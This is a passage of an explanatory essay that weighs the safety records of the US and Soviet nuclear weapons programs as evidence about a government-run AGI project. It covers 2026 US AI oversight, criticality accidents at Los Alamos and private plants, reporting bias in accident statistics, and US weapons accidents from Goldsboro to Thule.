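# Nuclear weapons programs' safety records as evidence about state-run AGI

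## The question, and how the bomb programs were run

The United States began building nuclear weapons in 1942, and the Soviet Union began its own crash program in 1945. Both governments worked in secret and in haste. The many accidents and failures that followed included chain reactions that killed laboratory workers, crashes of bombers carrying hydrogen bombs, rivers contaminated with radioactive waste, and false alarms of missile attack. After many of these events, engineers and officials changed weapons, plants and rules to fix the problems.

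That record bears on whether secretive, urgent state programs have handled catastrophic technical risk better or worse than private industry. The further question is whether the answer carries over to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. A state-run AGI project would be one directed by a government, whether through its own staff, contractors or nationalized companies. Even a fairly clear answer about the past could be weak evidence about AGI, because a plutonium plant and an AI system fail in different ways.

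Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, raised the question of state-run AGI on the weekend of February 28, 2026. While taking questions on X, he said it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", but added that this did not seem very likely on the current trajectory, as Futurism reported. Since then, the US government has moved toward supervising companies. On October 4, President Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his administration's new term for AI) and gave it 120 days to recommend how to oversee the technology, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). On December 3, its members met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had all signed a voluntary safety accord. They agreed that each company would have an internal team and an external auditor by December 31, and that minimum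 standards for internal controls would be set by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### From contracts to nationalization

Government control over AI ranges from mild to strong, and within about a year US officials tried or discussed most forms of it. The mildest is an ordinary purchase, though even that can come with pressure. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI signed its contract hours after the Department of War had blacklisted Anthropic as a "supply chain risk". Anthropic had wanted guarantees that its AI would not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Altman himself called the government's dispute with Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent", according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic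 rift* (2026).

Officials went further when they threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president put government orders ahead of a company's other business, to make Anthropic accept their contract terms. Cassel's *Sam Altman wonders* reports that Fortune's AI editor described this as "soft nationalization." The government also placed export controls on one Anthropic model, Fable 5, and later lifted them, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Floats Giving 5% Stake To Government*.

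Part-ownership is another route. In July 2026 OpenAI was in talks to give the federal government 5 percent of the company, a holding worth nearly $43 billion at the time. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* compares the offer with the government's stake of nearly 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel and its "golden share" in U.S. Steel. The golden share carries no equity, but it lets the government veto plant closures and other major decisions.

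A government can also direct a program itself and bring in companies as partners. Trump's executive order of November 24, 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and put the Department of Energy in charge. The department, an institutional descendant of the Manhattan Project, is to build a computing platform, train scientific models on federal data, and create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. This is a state AI program, but its stated purpose is science in fields such as fusion and biotechnology, and the order does not list AGI as a goal.

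The Genesis Mission is also modest in size. Its director, Darío Gil, said in FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that limited funding restricted what it could do. About 15 agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and industry partners had committed another $2.5 billion, much of it in computing time and access to models. Both chambers of Congress had rejected a $1.2 billion request for the department's AI and quantum office. The first year's awards covered 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

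In the most extreme case, the government takes over the leading laboratories. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts in *IV. The Project*, an essay in Situational Awareness, that they will merge under federal direction. Ackerman (2026) calls for public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. Adam Thierer opposes government control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

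Comparisons with the atomic bomb are common in this debate. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) cites a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation of a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI and Energy Secretary Chris Wright's reference to "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. She thinks such analogies are misguiding policy, partly because nuclear weapons have no counterpart to the public release of a powerful AI model, which strangers can then put to harmful use. But she acknowledges that both technologies can place great responsibility on individuals, such as a president with sole authority to launch or the head of an AI company deciding on a release.

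### Fission, plutonium and the units

Judging the nuclear record takes a little physics. When a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239 absorbs a neutron, it usually splits. This splitting, called fission, releases energy, two or three neutrons, and fragments that are mostly radioactive. If on average *k* of those neutrons cause another fission, *N* fissions become *N* × *k*ⁿ after *n* generations. The chain reaction dies out if *k* is below 1, holds steady if *k* is exactly 1 (as in a reactor at constant power), and grows if *k* is above 1. In a bomb, one generation takes around ten billionths of a second. If *k* is 2, one fission leads to about 10²⁴ fissions after eighty generations, which take less than a millionth of a second. That is roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

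The value of *k* depends on how much material there is, its shape, and what surrounds it. Neutrons leak out of a thin slab more easily than out of a sphere. Water slows them down, and slow neutrons cause fission more readily. Nearby metal or a human body can reflect some of them back. A bare sphere of plutonium metal has to weigh about 10 kilograms to sustain a chain reaction, but about half a kilogram can be enough in water. A worker can therefore start a reaction just by moving a solution into a vessel of the wrong shape. An unintended chain reaction like this is called a criticality accident. It releases a burst of radiation, usually without an explosion.

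Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so the weapons programs had to make it. Operators load a reactor with uranium, most of it uranium-238. A uranium-238 nucleus that captures a neutron turns into plutonium-239 over the following days. A reactor makes about one gram of plutonium for each megawatt of heat it sustains for a day. The first big American production reactor, designed to run at 250 megawatts, needed nearly a month to make the roughly six kilograms in the Nagasaki bomb. Workers store the spent fuel under water to cool, then dissolve it in acid and extract the plutonium. The fission fragments stay behind in an intensely radioactive liquid.

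A manager can get plutonium sooner by letting the irradiated fuel cool for less time, but this can expose people downwind to measurably more radiation. Iodine-131, a fission product that collects in the human thyroid, loses half its radioactivity every eight days. About a quarter remains after sixteen days of storage, compared with one part in 2,400 after ninety. Dissolving the fuel can release the remaining iodine through the chimney.

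Three kinds of quantity describe such releases, each with a modern unit and an older one that fills the documents of the period:

| Quantity | Modern unit | Older unit |
|---|---|---|
| Activity: how much radioactive material there is | becquerel (one decay per second) | curie (37 billion becquerels, about the activity of a gram of radium) |
| Absorbed dose: energy deposited in the body | gray (one joule per kilogram) | rad (0.01 gray) |
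| Weighted dose: absorbed dose adjusted for the type of radiation | sievert | rem (0.01 sievert) |

The average person receives about 2.4 thousandths of a sievert a year from natural sources. A whole-body dose of around 4 grays within a short time kills about half of people who get no medical treatment. The number of curies alone is a poor guide to harm, because a few curies of radioactive iodine in local milk might hurt people, while a million curies in a sound tank would not.

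### Who ran the two complexes

A weapons complex consists of the laboratories, reactors, factories and storage sites that make and maintain a country's nuclear weapons. The American one began under the Army, whose Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan Engineer District in August 1942. General Leslie Groves took command the next month. The government owned the main plants and everything they produced, but contractors operated most of them. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The University of California held the contract for Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs.

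Contractors continued to operate the sites after the war. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body of five commissioners, took over from the Army on January 1, 1947. By then, General Electric had replaced DuPont at Hanford. The Commission set production targets and safety requirements, paid the bills and classified the records, while the contractors hired the workers and ran the machinery. The government also shielded its contractors from most of the financial liability for a nuclear accident. The American record is therefore partly a record of private firms, but these firms had one customer, no competitors and little to lose in court. Finished weapons went to the armed forces, which stored and flew them, so most weapons accidents (crashes, fires and losses involving a nuclear weapon) happened while the military had them.

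From 1954 the Commission also licensed private power reactors while promoting the industry that built them. Congress split the Commission up in 1974. Licensing went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, while weapons work went to a development agency and then, in 1977, to the Department of Energy. Most weapons sites were outside the new regulator's authority. Contractors still operate sixteen of the department's seventeen national laboratories, and they could easily operate an American AGI project under the same department too.

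The Soviet state ran its bomb program without private firms. On August 20, 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin's government created a Special Committee under Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the security police, and beneath it a First Chief Directorate to manage the work. Prisoners did much of the construction. The plutonium plant in the southern Urals, later named Mayak, started its first reactor in June 1948, and the first Soviet bomb test followed in August 1949. After Stalin's death, the Directorate became part of a new Ministry of Medium Machine Building, whose name gave no indication of its nuclear work. The ministry controlled uranium mines, reactors, bomb factories and design bureaus, along with closed towns that were left off Soviet maps. Yefim Slavsky led the organization for nearly thirty years.

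### Four things inside "state-run"

When people call the bomb programs state-run, they usually mean several things together. *Ownership* concerns who holds the plant and who pays when it fails. *Secrecy* concerns who may know what happens inside. *Urgency* is pressure on the schedule, from a war or a rival. *Self-regulation* is an arrangement in which the body that runs a hazardous activity also sets and enforces its safety rules. Both weapons complexes had all four in their early decades, which makes it hard to tell from their accidents alone which of the four did the damage. Elsewhere they come apart:

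| Activity | Owner | Secrecy | Urgency | Who sets the safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford under the Atomic Energy Commission | Federal government | High | High | The Commission |
| Mayak under the ministry | Soviet state | Very high | High | Mostly the ministry |
| Power reactors of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility | Federal government | Low | Ordinary | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
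| A leading US AI company in late 2026 | Shareholders | Trade secrets | High | Mostly the company |

The last row gives reason to doubt that private ownership would settle the matter. The AI companies are racing one another, they guard their methods, and under the accord they hire their own auditors. The Genesis Mission combines these conditions differently. It is a federal program with a deadline for nearly every step, but Trump launched it in a public order. The order requires a yearly report to the president on the platform's capabilities, users, results and partnerships, but does not list accidents among the topics.

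The implications for AGI depend heavily on which of the four mattered. If the harm at Hanford and Mayak came mainly from self-regulation, a government could address that by giving an outside body the power to stop its AGI project. If it came from urgency, nationalization would help only to the extent that it slowed the race, and a state that nationalizes AI to beat a rival would probably not slow down. If ownership itself was at fault, because a state can excuse itself from damages and does not go bankrupt, the case against a government project is much harder to answer. A government can also regulate AI strictly without owning it. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* describes a Senate bill of that kind, which would ban superintelligence outright and make companies suspend advanced work until a new federal department had set safety requirements.

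### What a fair comparison needs

No private company has ever built a nuclear arsenal on its own account, so the weapons complexes have no direct private counterpart. They can only be compared with related private facilities, and the comparison is useful only if the hazards are similar. A commercial plant that handles plutonium solution is a reasonable match for a military one. A power reactor is a weaker match for a plutonium production reactor, since the two differ in design and purpose, and a coal mine is almost useless as a comparison for either.

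Accident counts also need an exposure base, the amount of activity (hours, reactor-years, weapon-years) they are divided by to get a rate. For example, a hypothetical operator with four accidents in 2,000 reactor-years has a lower rate (0.002 a year) than one with a single accident in 100 reactor-years (0.01 a year). But with so few accidents, chance could account for the difference. If accidents occur independently at a constant rate, the 95 percent range is about 0.0005 to 0.005 for the first operator and about 0.0003 to 0.056 for the second. The ranges overlap, and nobody could say with confidence which operator is safer. Even zero accidents in *n* years is compatible with a true rate as high as about 3/*n*.

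Reporting also affects the accident rate that outsiders see, which is the true rate multiplied by the share of accidents that becomes public. An operator that discloses one accident in five therefore looks five times safer than it is. The disclosure lag, the time between an accident and its first public acknowledgement by those responsible, can run to decades in a secret program, so its most recent years may look the safest because their records are still classified. Near misses, events that could have become catastrophes but were stopped by a safeguard, a person or chance, are even harder to document, because they often leave no damage as evidence.

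This bias does not always favor governments. Declassification has opened parts of the weapons complexes to scrutiny that few private firms have undergone, while AI companies have so far decided for themselves much of what to disclose. According to MeriTalk, Jay Clayton, who heads the Super Intelligence Force, is considering making incident reports mandatory, partly because AI agents from Anthropic filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department website during tests.

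Criticality accidents come closer to meeting these conditions than most of the nuclear record. The physics is the same in every country, and American and Russian specialists eventually compiled their cases in a joint review. But the specialists lacked a good count of the hours workers had spent handling the material safely.

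## Accident investigations: criticality accidents at Los Alamos and elsewhere

Criticality accidents killed three workers at Los Alamos: Harry Daghlian, Louis Slotin and Cecil Kelley. Daghlian and Slotin were physicists who died in 1945 and 1946 after experiments with the same piece of plutonium. Kelley was an operator recovering plutonium from waste when his accident happened on December 30, 1958. In all three cases, people at the laboratory had good reason to know about the hazard beforehand.

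### Two deaths from one plutonium core

A small share of the neutrons from fission, about 0.2 percent in plutonium, come out late, some of them many seconds after the nucleus splits. A chain reaction that needs these late neutrons to grow usually grows slowly enough for someone to respond. If *k* exceeds 1 without them, the reaction is called prompt critical, and in plutonium metal it can grow a thousandfold in less than a thousandth of a second. The metal then heats up and expands, more neutrons escape, and the burst ends. People nearby may see a blue flash, but the metal usually stays in one piece.

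On August 21, 1945, Daghlian was measuring how well tungsten carbide reflects neutrons by stacking 4.4-kilogram bricks of it around a 6.2-kilogram plutonium sphere, which was too small to go critical by itself. He was working alone and late at night, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Dragon Bites Twice*, although an Army guard was in the building. His neutron counters showed that the last brick would set off a chain reaction, but he dropped it onto the middle of the stack as he withdrew it. About 10¹⁶ nuclei split, releasing roughly enough heat to bring a liter of water to a boil. Daghlian pushed the brick off and took the stack apart by hand. He received about 510 rem (5.1 sieverts) and died on September 15. The guard received about 50 rem.

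Los Alamos had already had two accidental chain reactions that year, in February and June, and the June one produced about four times as many fissions as Daghlian's. Daghlian's death led to stricter safety measures, according to the Nuclear Museum, but experimenters kept working within arm's reach of the plutonium. In 1946 the laboratory chose Pajarito Canyon for this work because its isolation would protect everyone else. Colleagues later recalled that the physicist Enrico Fermi had warned Slotin he would be dead within a year if he kept working that way.

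Explaining why hand methods continued requires some inference. Managers could blame Daghlian's death on his working alone at night, which a rule could prevent, whereas remote handling required new machines. They also had a deadline. According to the Linda Hall Library, the core was intended for Operation Crossroads, the bomb tests at Bikini Atoll in July 1946.

On May 21, 1946, Slotin was showing colleagues how to bring the same core close to criticality, this time with a pair of hollow beryllium half-shells as the reflector. He held the upper one with his thumb through a hole in the top and kept it from closing by resting its edge on the tip of a screwdriver. When the screwdriver slipped, he scattered the shells with his hands almost at once and, according to the Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident*, probably stopped the reaction in less than half a second. About a third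 as many nuclei split as in Daghlian's accident, but Slotin was hunched over the assembly and received about 2,100 rem, four times Daghlian's dose. He died nine days later. A rule against working alone would not have helped him, since seven other people were in the room. They received between 37 and 360 rem.

Los Alamos then halted its criticality work, according to the Nuclear Museum's account of research by the historian Alex Wellerstein. When the experiments resumed, operators ran them from a distance. The experimenters still made mistakes, and *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) lists eight more accidents in Los Alamos experiments by the end of 1962, none of them fatal. In 1951, for example, two large pieces of uranium swung too close together in a water tank and produced ten times as many fissions as Daghlian's stack, but nobody received a dose.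 Hugh Paxton, who worked at Pajarito for decades, recalls in the review's foreword that a quarter of a mile separated the operators from the machines.

### Kelley's tank

Distance protected the experimenters, but workers in the plutonium plant stood next to their equipment all day. Operators in Kelley's plant dissolved slag, used crucibles and other waste in acid, then extracted the plutonium with an organic solvent. The solutions normally held less than 0.1 gram of plutonium per liter, far too little for a chain reaction. But Kelley's tank was about a meter wide, so its shape would not prevent one if a richer solution got in. Safety depended on operators following a procedure that sent plutonium-rich solids to narrower vessels, which specialists describe as having "favorable geometry."

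Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory (1959) reconstructed the accident. Workers were emptying and cleaning the plant's vessels for an inventory. Somebody washed solids from two vessels into a third, and much of the plutonium then went into Kelley's tank with the remaining liquid. There the plutonium collected in the solvent, which floated on the watery solution. The floating layer held 3.27 kilograms of plutonium at about 20 grams per liter, at least 200 times the usual concentration. It was 203 millimeters thick and would have gone critical at 210, according to McLaughlin and colleagues.

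At 4:35 in the afternoon Kelley switched on the stirrer while looking into the tank through a sight glass. The stirrer forced liquid up the walls, which pushed the solvent inward and made its layer thicker in the middle. The tank probably went critical within about a second, and 1.5 × 10¹⁷ nuclei split, fifteen times as many as in Daghlian's accident. Further stirring mixed the layers and diluted the plutonium to less than 7 grams per liter, too thin to sustain a chain reaction in any volume. Kelley ran outside and called out that he was burning up. Two colleagues, apparently suspecting an acid burn, led him to a shower. They received 134 and 53 rem and had no apparent lasting effects.

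The investigators estimated the dose to Kelley's upper torso at 12,000 rem, plus or minus 50%. Los Alamos Science's *The Cecil Kelley Criticality Accident* (1995) gives a much lower first estimate of 3,600 rad, which is an average over his whole body based on the radioactive sodium in his blood. He died about 35 hours after the accident. The immediate cause was heart failure from the radiation to his chest, according to Memorial University's *The Los Alamos "Cecil Kelly" Accident, December 1958*, which reprints a 1961 medical account.

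The laboratory had finished a criticality review of the whole plant about a month earlier. It planned to install equipment in June and July 1959 that would make safety less dependent on procedure. Until then it would rely on better sampling, more training and the existing rules, which had worked for seven and a half years. That record was weak evidence of safety, because by the 3/*n* rule, zero accidents in 7.5 years is compatible with a true rate as high as 0.4 a year. After Kelley's death, the laboratory installed vessels of favorable geometry in about six weeks, before it restarted the plant, so managers could evidently have made the change much faster than planned.

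The laboratory investigated itself, but it distributed its report on February 20, 1959, seven weeks after Kelley died, and the Department of Commerce sold copies for 50 cents. The report describes the breach of procedure, the earlier review and the delayed equipment. In Daghlian's case, the Linda Hall Library notes, nobody knew for a long time what had happened to him because of secrecy restrictions. The laboratory had become much more willing to publish its mistakes, although the government still owned it and it still designed bombs.

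### The joint review

Los Alamos published its first review of criticality accidents in 1967 and revised it in 1989. Three American and three Russian specialists wrote the 2000 edition, questioning people with first-hand knowledge of the Soviet accidents. It covers 60 accidents, but none at large power reactors. Of these, 22 happened in process plants, where nobody intended a chain reaction, and 38 happened in experiments or research reactors, where operators meant to approach or sustain one.

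| Decade | Process plants | Experiments and research reactors |
|---|---|---|
| 1940s | 0 | 5 |
| 1950s | 6 | 16 |
| 1960s | 11 | 13 |
| 1970s | 3 | 2 |
| 1980s | 0 | 1 |
| 1990s | 2 | 1 |

(The 1950s figure includes a Canadian accident that the reviewers could date only to the late 1940s or early 1950s.)

Thirteen of the process accidents happened in the Soviet Union or Russia, seven of them at Mayak. The United States had seven, and Britain and Japan had one each. The process accidents killed nine people: five Soviet workers, two Americans and two Japanese. Accidents with experiments and reactors killed another twelve, including three men at a small Army reactor in Idaho in 1961. The United States had 26 of the 38 accidents in that category.

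The Soviet accidents show how much late disclosure can distort a comparison. The 1989 edition described eight process accidents, seven American and one British, although the Soviet Union had had twelve by then. Anyone who used that edition to compare Soviet and American plants would have concluded that the Soviet plants had a perfect record, when they had had more accidents and more deaths than the American ones.

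McLaughlin and colleagues found that every process accident had several causes, with human error the dominant one. Equipment failure played a minor part or none, and none of the accidents came from a specialist's faulty calculation. Supervisors, senior managers and regulators shared responsibility in every case. Most of the accidents happened in the peak years of the Cold War, when governments prioritized high production. Before the first Soviet accident in 1953, nearly all Soviet process vessels had unfavorable geometry, because wide vessels hold more and so increase output. By 1968 the plants had replaced more than 95 percent of them. The pressure to produce therefore affected the design of the plants as well as the behavior of the people in them.

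The reviewers also blame at least one death on a supervisor who was too anxious to correct a problem before management found out. They recommend that policies encourage workers to report their own errors, even if that means punishing them less.

### Two private plants

In two of the 22 process accidents, a private company owned the plant. United Nuclear opened its plant at Wood River Junction, Rhode Island, in March 1964 to recover highly enriched uranium from scrap. Operators there washed traces of uranium out of a used solvent by shaking it in narrow 11-liter bottles. The work was tedious, and on July 16 a supervisor let an operator use a tank 18 inches wide instead. The company's license did not cover washing this solvent by any method.

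A week later, workers cleared a blocked pipe and stored the resulting solution in identical bottles. It held 256 grams of uranium per liter, hundreds of times as much as the solvent. The bottles were correctly labeled, but on the evening of July 24 an operator picked one up by mistake and poured it into the tank. He received about 10,000 rad and died 49 hours later. When the plant superintendent went in and switched off the stirrer, the liquid changed shape and apparently caused a second burst. He and the shift supervisor received about 60 and 100 rad, and nobody realized there had been a second burst until specialists estimated the two men's doses.

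The other accident at a private company happened in Tokaimura, Japan, on September 30, 1999. The fuel company JCO was preparing uranium solution for Joyo, an experimental reactor run by a state institute. JCO's license called for narrow storage columns, but their drain was about 10 centimeters above the floor, which made it hard to fill the product containers, so the workers used a wide tank. They kept each batch to the limit of 2.4 kilograms of uranium but combined the batches in the same tank, which went critical as they poured in the seventh.

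The reaction continued for about twenty hours, until teams drained the water from a cooling jacket around the tank. The water had been reflecting neutrons back inside. Two workers died, one after 82 days and the other after 210. About 200 nearby residents had to leave their homes. None of them received more than 25 millisieverts, about ten years of natural background radiation. JCO was unprepared partly because its license agreement said that a criticality accident was not a credible event.

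In these cases, as in Kelley's, a wide vessel was available, safety depended on procedure, and workers put in far more fissile material than the vessel could safely hold. JCO pressed its staff to be more efficient, much as weapons plants had production targets to meet. Both private plants had outside regulators, but this did little good. McLaughlin and colleagues point out that regulators had not visited Wood River Junction in the 131 days between its opening and the accident, and that at Tokaimura the authorities shared the company's belief that an accident could not happen. Regulation could be just as weak at a state plant. A factory in Novosibirsk switched to more highly enriched uranium without consulting the Russian regulator, and more than a decade later, in 1997, it had a criticality accident.

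Ownership may have made more difference after an accident. The Japanese government decided to cancel JCO's license. By contrast, the government-owned Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge restarted within three days of a 1958 accident that gave five workers around 300 rem or more, and a Soviet process line was running again within 12 hours of an accident in 1963. But Hanford's Recuplex operation, also government-owned, closed permanently after its accident in 1962. The reviewers conclude that administrative considerations, not the severity of the accident, seem to have determined how long plants stayed shut.

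### Why the counts give no rates

Twenty of the 22 process accidents happened at government-owned plants, although contractors ran the plants in the six American cases. Governments also did most of the work with plutonium and highly enriched uranium, so these counts don't mean that they were ten times as dangerous. A fair comparison would have to adjust for how much of this work each sector did, and nobody has counted the private share.

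Private plants had two of the 22 accidents, so their accident rate would equal the state rate if they did about 9 percent of the work. If they did only 3 percent, their rate would be more than three times the state rate, and if they did 20 percent, it would be less than half. Chance adds to this uncertainty. At the 95 percent confidence level, two accidents out of 22 are compatible with equal rates for any private share of the work between about 1 and 29 percent.

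Both accidents at private plants were fatal, compared with four of the twenty at state plants, but this difference could be due to chance. If ownership did not affect whether an accident killed someone, both private accidents would still be among the six fatal ones about one time in fifteen. Survival also depended heavily on luck, such as whether a worker happened to be leaning over the tank.

The same gap affects comparisons over time. Around 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union each had about one process accident a year, and the frequency later fell to about one every ten years. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020) credits better standards, sturdier designs, shared lessons and stronger oversight. It dates the last American criticality accident to 1978 and the last reported one anywhere to 1999. Safety very likely did improve, because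 replacing wide vessels removed the condition behind most of the early accidents. But the amount of work also changed. The reviewers attribute the lack of process accidents before 1953 partly to the small scale of operations, and many weapons plants cut production or closed as the Cold War ended. Nobody can say how much of the decline came from safer work rather than less work.

### Los Alamos since 2011

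Accident lists also leave out near misses. In August 2011, technicians at PF-4, the plutonium facility at Los Alamos, broke the criticality limits by placing eight plutonium rods close together to photograph them. No chain reaction started, so it does not count as a criticality accident. When a supervisor noticed, the technicians moved the rods apart by hand. Clearing the room first would have been safer, because hands reflect neutrons and could have set off a chain reaction. More than fifty years after Kelley's death, the laboratory still relied partly on workers following rules about where to put plutonium.

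Many of the laboratory's criticality specialists left afterward. In June 2013 its director, Charles McMillan, halted most plutonium work at PF-4 while staff reviewed the procedures. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a federal body that can advise but cannot order a shutdown, had also been raising concerns. The laboratory resumed operations in stages over several years. A state weapons laboratory was thus willing to lose years of production even though there had been no death or burst of radiation. After Kelley's death in 1959, by comparison, managers restarted the plant in about six weeks.

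Production pressure has since returned. Los Alamos is to make at least 30 plutonium pits (the cores of nuclear weapons) a year, and in October 2024 the government certified the new program's first pit for the stockpile.

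## Official tallies and declassified reports: US weapons accidents and false alarms

Once a plutonium pit is inside a finished weapon, the armed forces store and transport the weapon and keep it ready for use. The United States has built almost 70,000 nuclear weapons, and none has detonated by accident, as the journalist Eric Schlosser pointed out in Nextgov's *Q&A* (2013). But the armed forces have dropped, burned and lost many of them. Counts of these mishaps range from 32 to more than a thousand.

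### Why the counts differ

The Defense Department lists 32 nuclear weapons accidents between 1950 and 1980. It counts any event that involved a nuclear weapon or component and led to a launch that could have started a war, a nuclear detonation, a fire or conventional explosion, contamination, loss or theft, or a danger to the public. The Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981) reprints the list with critical comments.

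This definition includes accidents that could not have caused a nuclear explosion. Early bombs had a removable nuclear core, which crews often carried separately or left behind. If a bomb crashed without its core, its conventional explosive could go off but had no core to compress. Sixteen of the 32 accidents involved no complete weapon with its core in place. In one of them, in 1956, a bomber disappeared over the Mediterranean with two cores in carrying cases and no bomb.

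Schlosser used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain a much longer list, the Defense Atomic Support Agency's *Accidents and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (1967). In *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (Drollette, 2023), he says it runs to 225 pages and covers about 1,000 events. Many were trivial, and several involved inert training weapons, but an accident with a training weapon could still reveal a serious fault. In the first entry, a crew unloaded an inert bomb from an aircraft without disconnecting its arming wires. The wires pulled out as the bomb came down, and the normal firing sequence ran all the way to the detonators. Very similar accidents had happened three other times. In another entry, a crew member on a 22-hour mission reached for the bomb-bay door lever, hit the bomb release instead, and dropped a Mark 15 hydrogen bomb.

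Two more figures come from work at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, which designs the arming and firing systems of American weapons. A 1970 study for Sandia found that at least 1,200 weapons had been in "significant" accidents and incidents, according to Nextgov. Truthdig's *When the Eastern Seaboard Nearly Became a Fallout Zone* cites a *Guardian* report of at least 700 such events involving 1,250 weapons. The counts therefore differ partly because they count different things:

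| Count | Unit | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Accidents under the Defense Department's definition | 1950 to 1980 |
| About 1,000 | Accidents and incidents of any severity | July 1957 to March 1967 |
| At least 700 | "Significant" accidents and incidents | 1950 to 1968 |
| At least 1,200 | Weapons in "significant" accidents and incidents | 1950 to March 1968 |

Definitions do not explain every omission. In January 1961, an F-100 fighter at Lakenheath, an American base in England, dropped its fuel tanks when the pilot started the engines. The fuel caught fire, and flames engulfed a Mark 28 hydrogen bomb under the plane. Firefighters put out the fire before the bomb's explosive could detonate. The accident fits the department's definition but is missing from the list. Schlosser says the American and British governments both denied that it had happened.

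The Defense Department's official list omits this accident but includes a nearly identical one from two years earlier, when an F-100 at a base in the Pacific also dropped its fuel tanks and caught fire during a practice alert. The earlier accident was less dangerous because the bomb had no core. An entry in the longer list seems to describe this earlier fire, and adds that it melted the bomb's nose and exposed the detonators.

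The department also stated that the Army had never had an accident serious enough to include in its list, yet smoke once poured from a warhead on an Army Nike missile after a short circuit. Maggelet and Oskins (2014) note in *How Many Broken Arrows?* that the list omits four 1962 accidents with Thor missiles, although the department had told the press about at least two of them at the time. The official total rose from 17 in 1968 to about 27 in 1977 and 32 after a missile exploded in Arkansas in 1980, an accident that prompted the current list, according to Unredacted's *Document Friday Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (2013).

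Sandia, like the public, had incomplete information, because the Pentagon did not tell it about hundreds of incidents that the Pentagon considered minor. Schlosser says that Bob Peurifoy and Bill Stevens, two of Sandia's leading safety engineers, had never heard of many of the events on the longer list until he showed it to them decades later. Wellerstein (2014), in *Accidents and the bomb*, thinks this explains why official accounts of the same accident often contradict each other. Air Force commanders believed the weapons were safe, while the engineers who knew how the circuits could fail did not hear about all the accidents.

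Sandia had anticipated this problem. In 1959 its physicist Carl Carlson recommended that the Defense Department report every accident and incident to the Atomic Energy Commission, according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), a collection of declassified documents. Engineers needed to know about faults in order to fix them.

### From Goldsboro to Damascus

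In the late 1950s the United States began deploying bombs with the nuclear core sealed inside. Crews could use these "sealed-pit" weapons much faster, but any crash of a plane carrying one involved a complete weapon. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental detonation a "negligible factor", partly because four separate control mechanisms had to operate first. A briefing officer told President Eisenhower that the probability "approaches zero." Soon afterwards the Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's bombers and long-range missiles, began keeping some armed bombers in the air at all times, a practice called airborne alert.

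One of these bombers, a B-52, broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, on January 24, 1961, after its right wing failed. Three of the eight crew members died. Two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs fell out, each with a yield of 4 megatons, about 260 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

The first bomb went through almost its entire arming sequence. As the aircraft broke up, it pulled out the pins that kept the bomb's generator from starting. The parachute opened, and the timer and batteries worked as they would have over a target. But the crew had left an arm/safe switch at "safe," and the open switch kept the unit that fires the detonators from charging. The bomb landed nearly intact.

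The second bomb's parachute did not open, so its timer never turned on the high-voltage battery. The bomb broke apart when it hit the ground. Its arm/safe switch had also been set to "safe". The impact turned the switch's indicator to "armed" but wrecked the contacts that would have carried the current. The Air Force dug 50 feet into the waterlogged field but did not recover one of the parts, which contained uranium. It then bought the right to stop anyone from digging there.

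On January 17, 1966, a B-52 on airborne alert collided with its refueling tanker over Palomares, a village in southern Spain. Seven of the eleven men on the two aircraft died. Of the four bombs aboard, one landed fairly intact and another fell into the sea, where the Navy recovered it on April 7. The conventional explosive in the other two (three, according to the National Security Archive) detonated on impact and scattered plutonium over the fields. American crews removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation.

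The bombs at Palomares produced no nuclear yield, but nothing in their design contained the plutonium once their conventional explosives detonated. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had warned in 1958 that a crash of a sealed-pit weapon could spread plutonium and require an evacuation and cleanup. The Strategic Air Command continued its armed flights after Palomares proved him right.

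On January 21, 1968, a fire broke out in the cabin of another B-52 near Thule, an American air base in Greenland. Six of the seven crew members survived by bailing out. The plane crashed on the sea ice, and all four of its bombs broke up. Workers spent four months removing 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow and debris. Denmark, which governed Greenland, had already prohibited nuclear weapons there.

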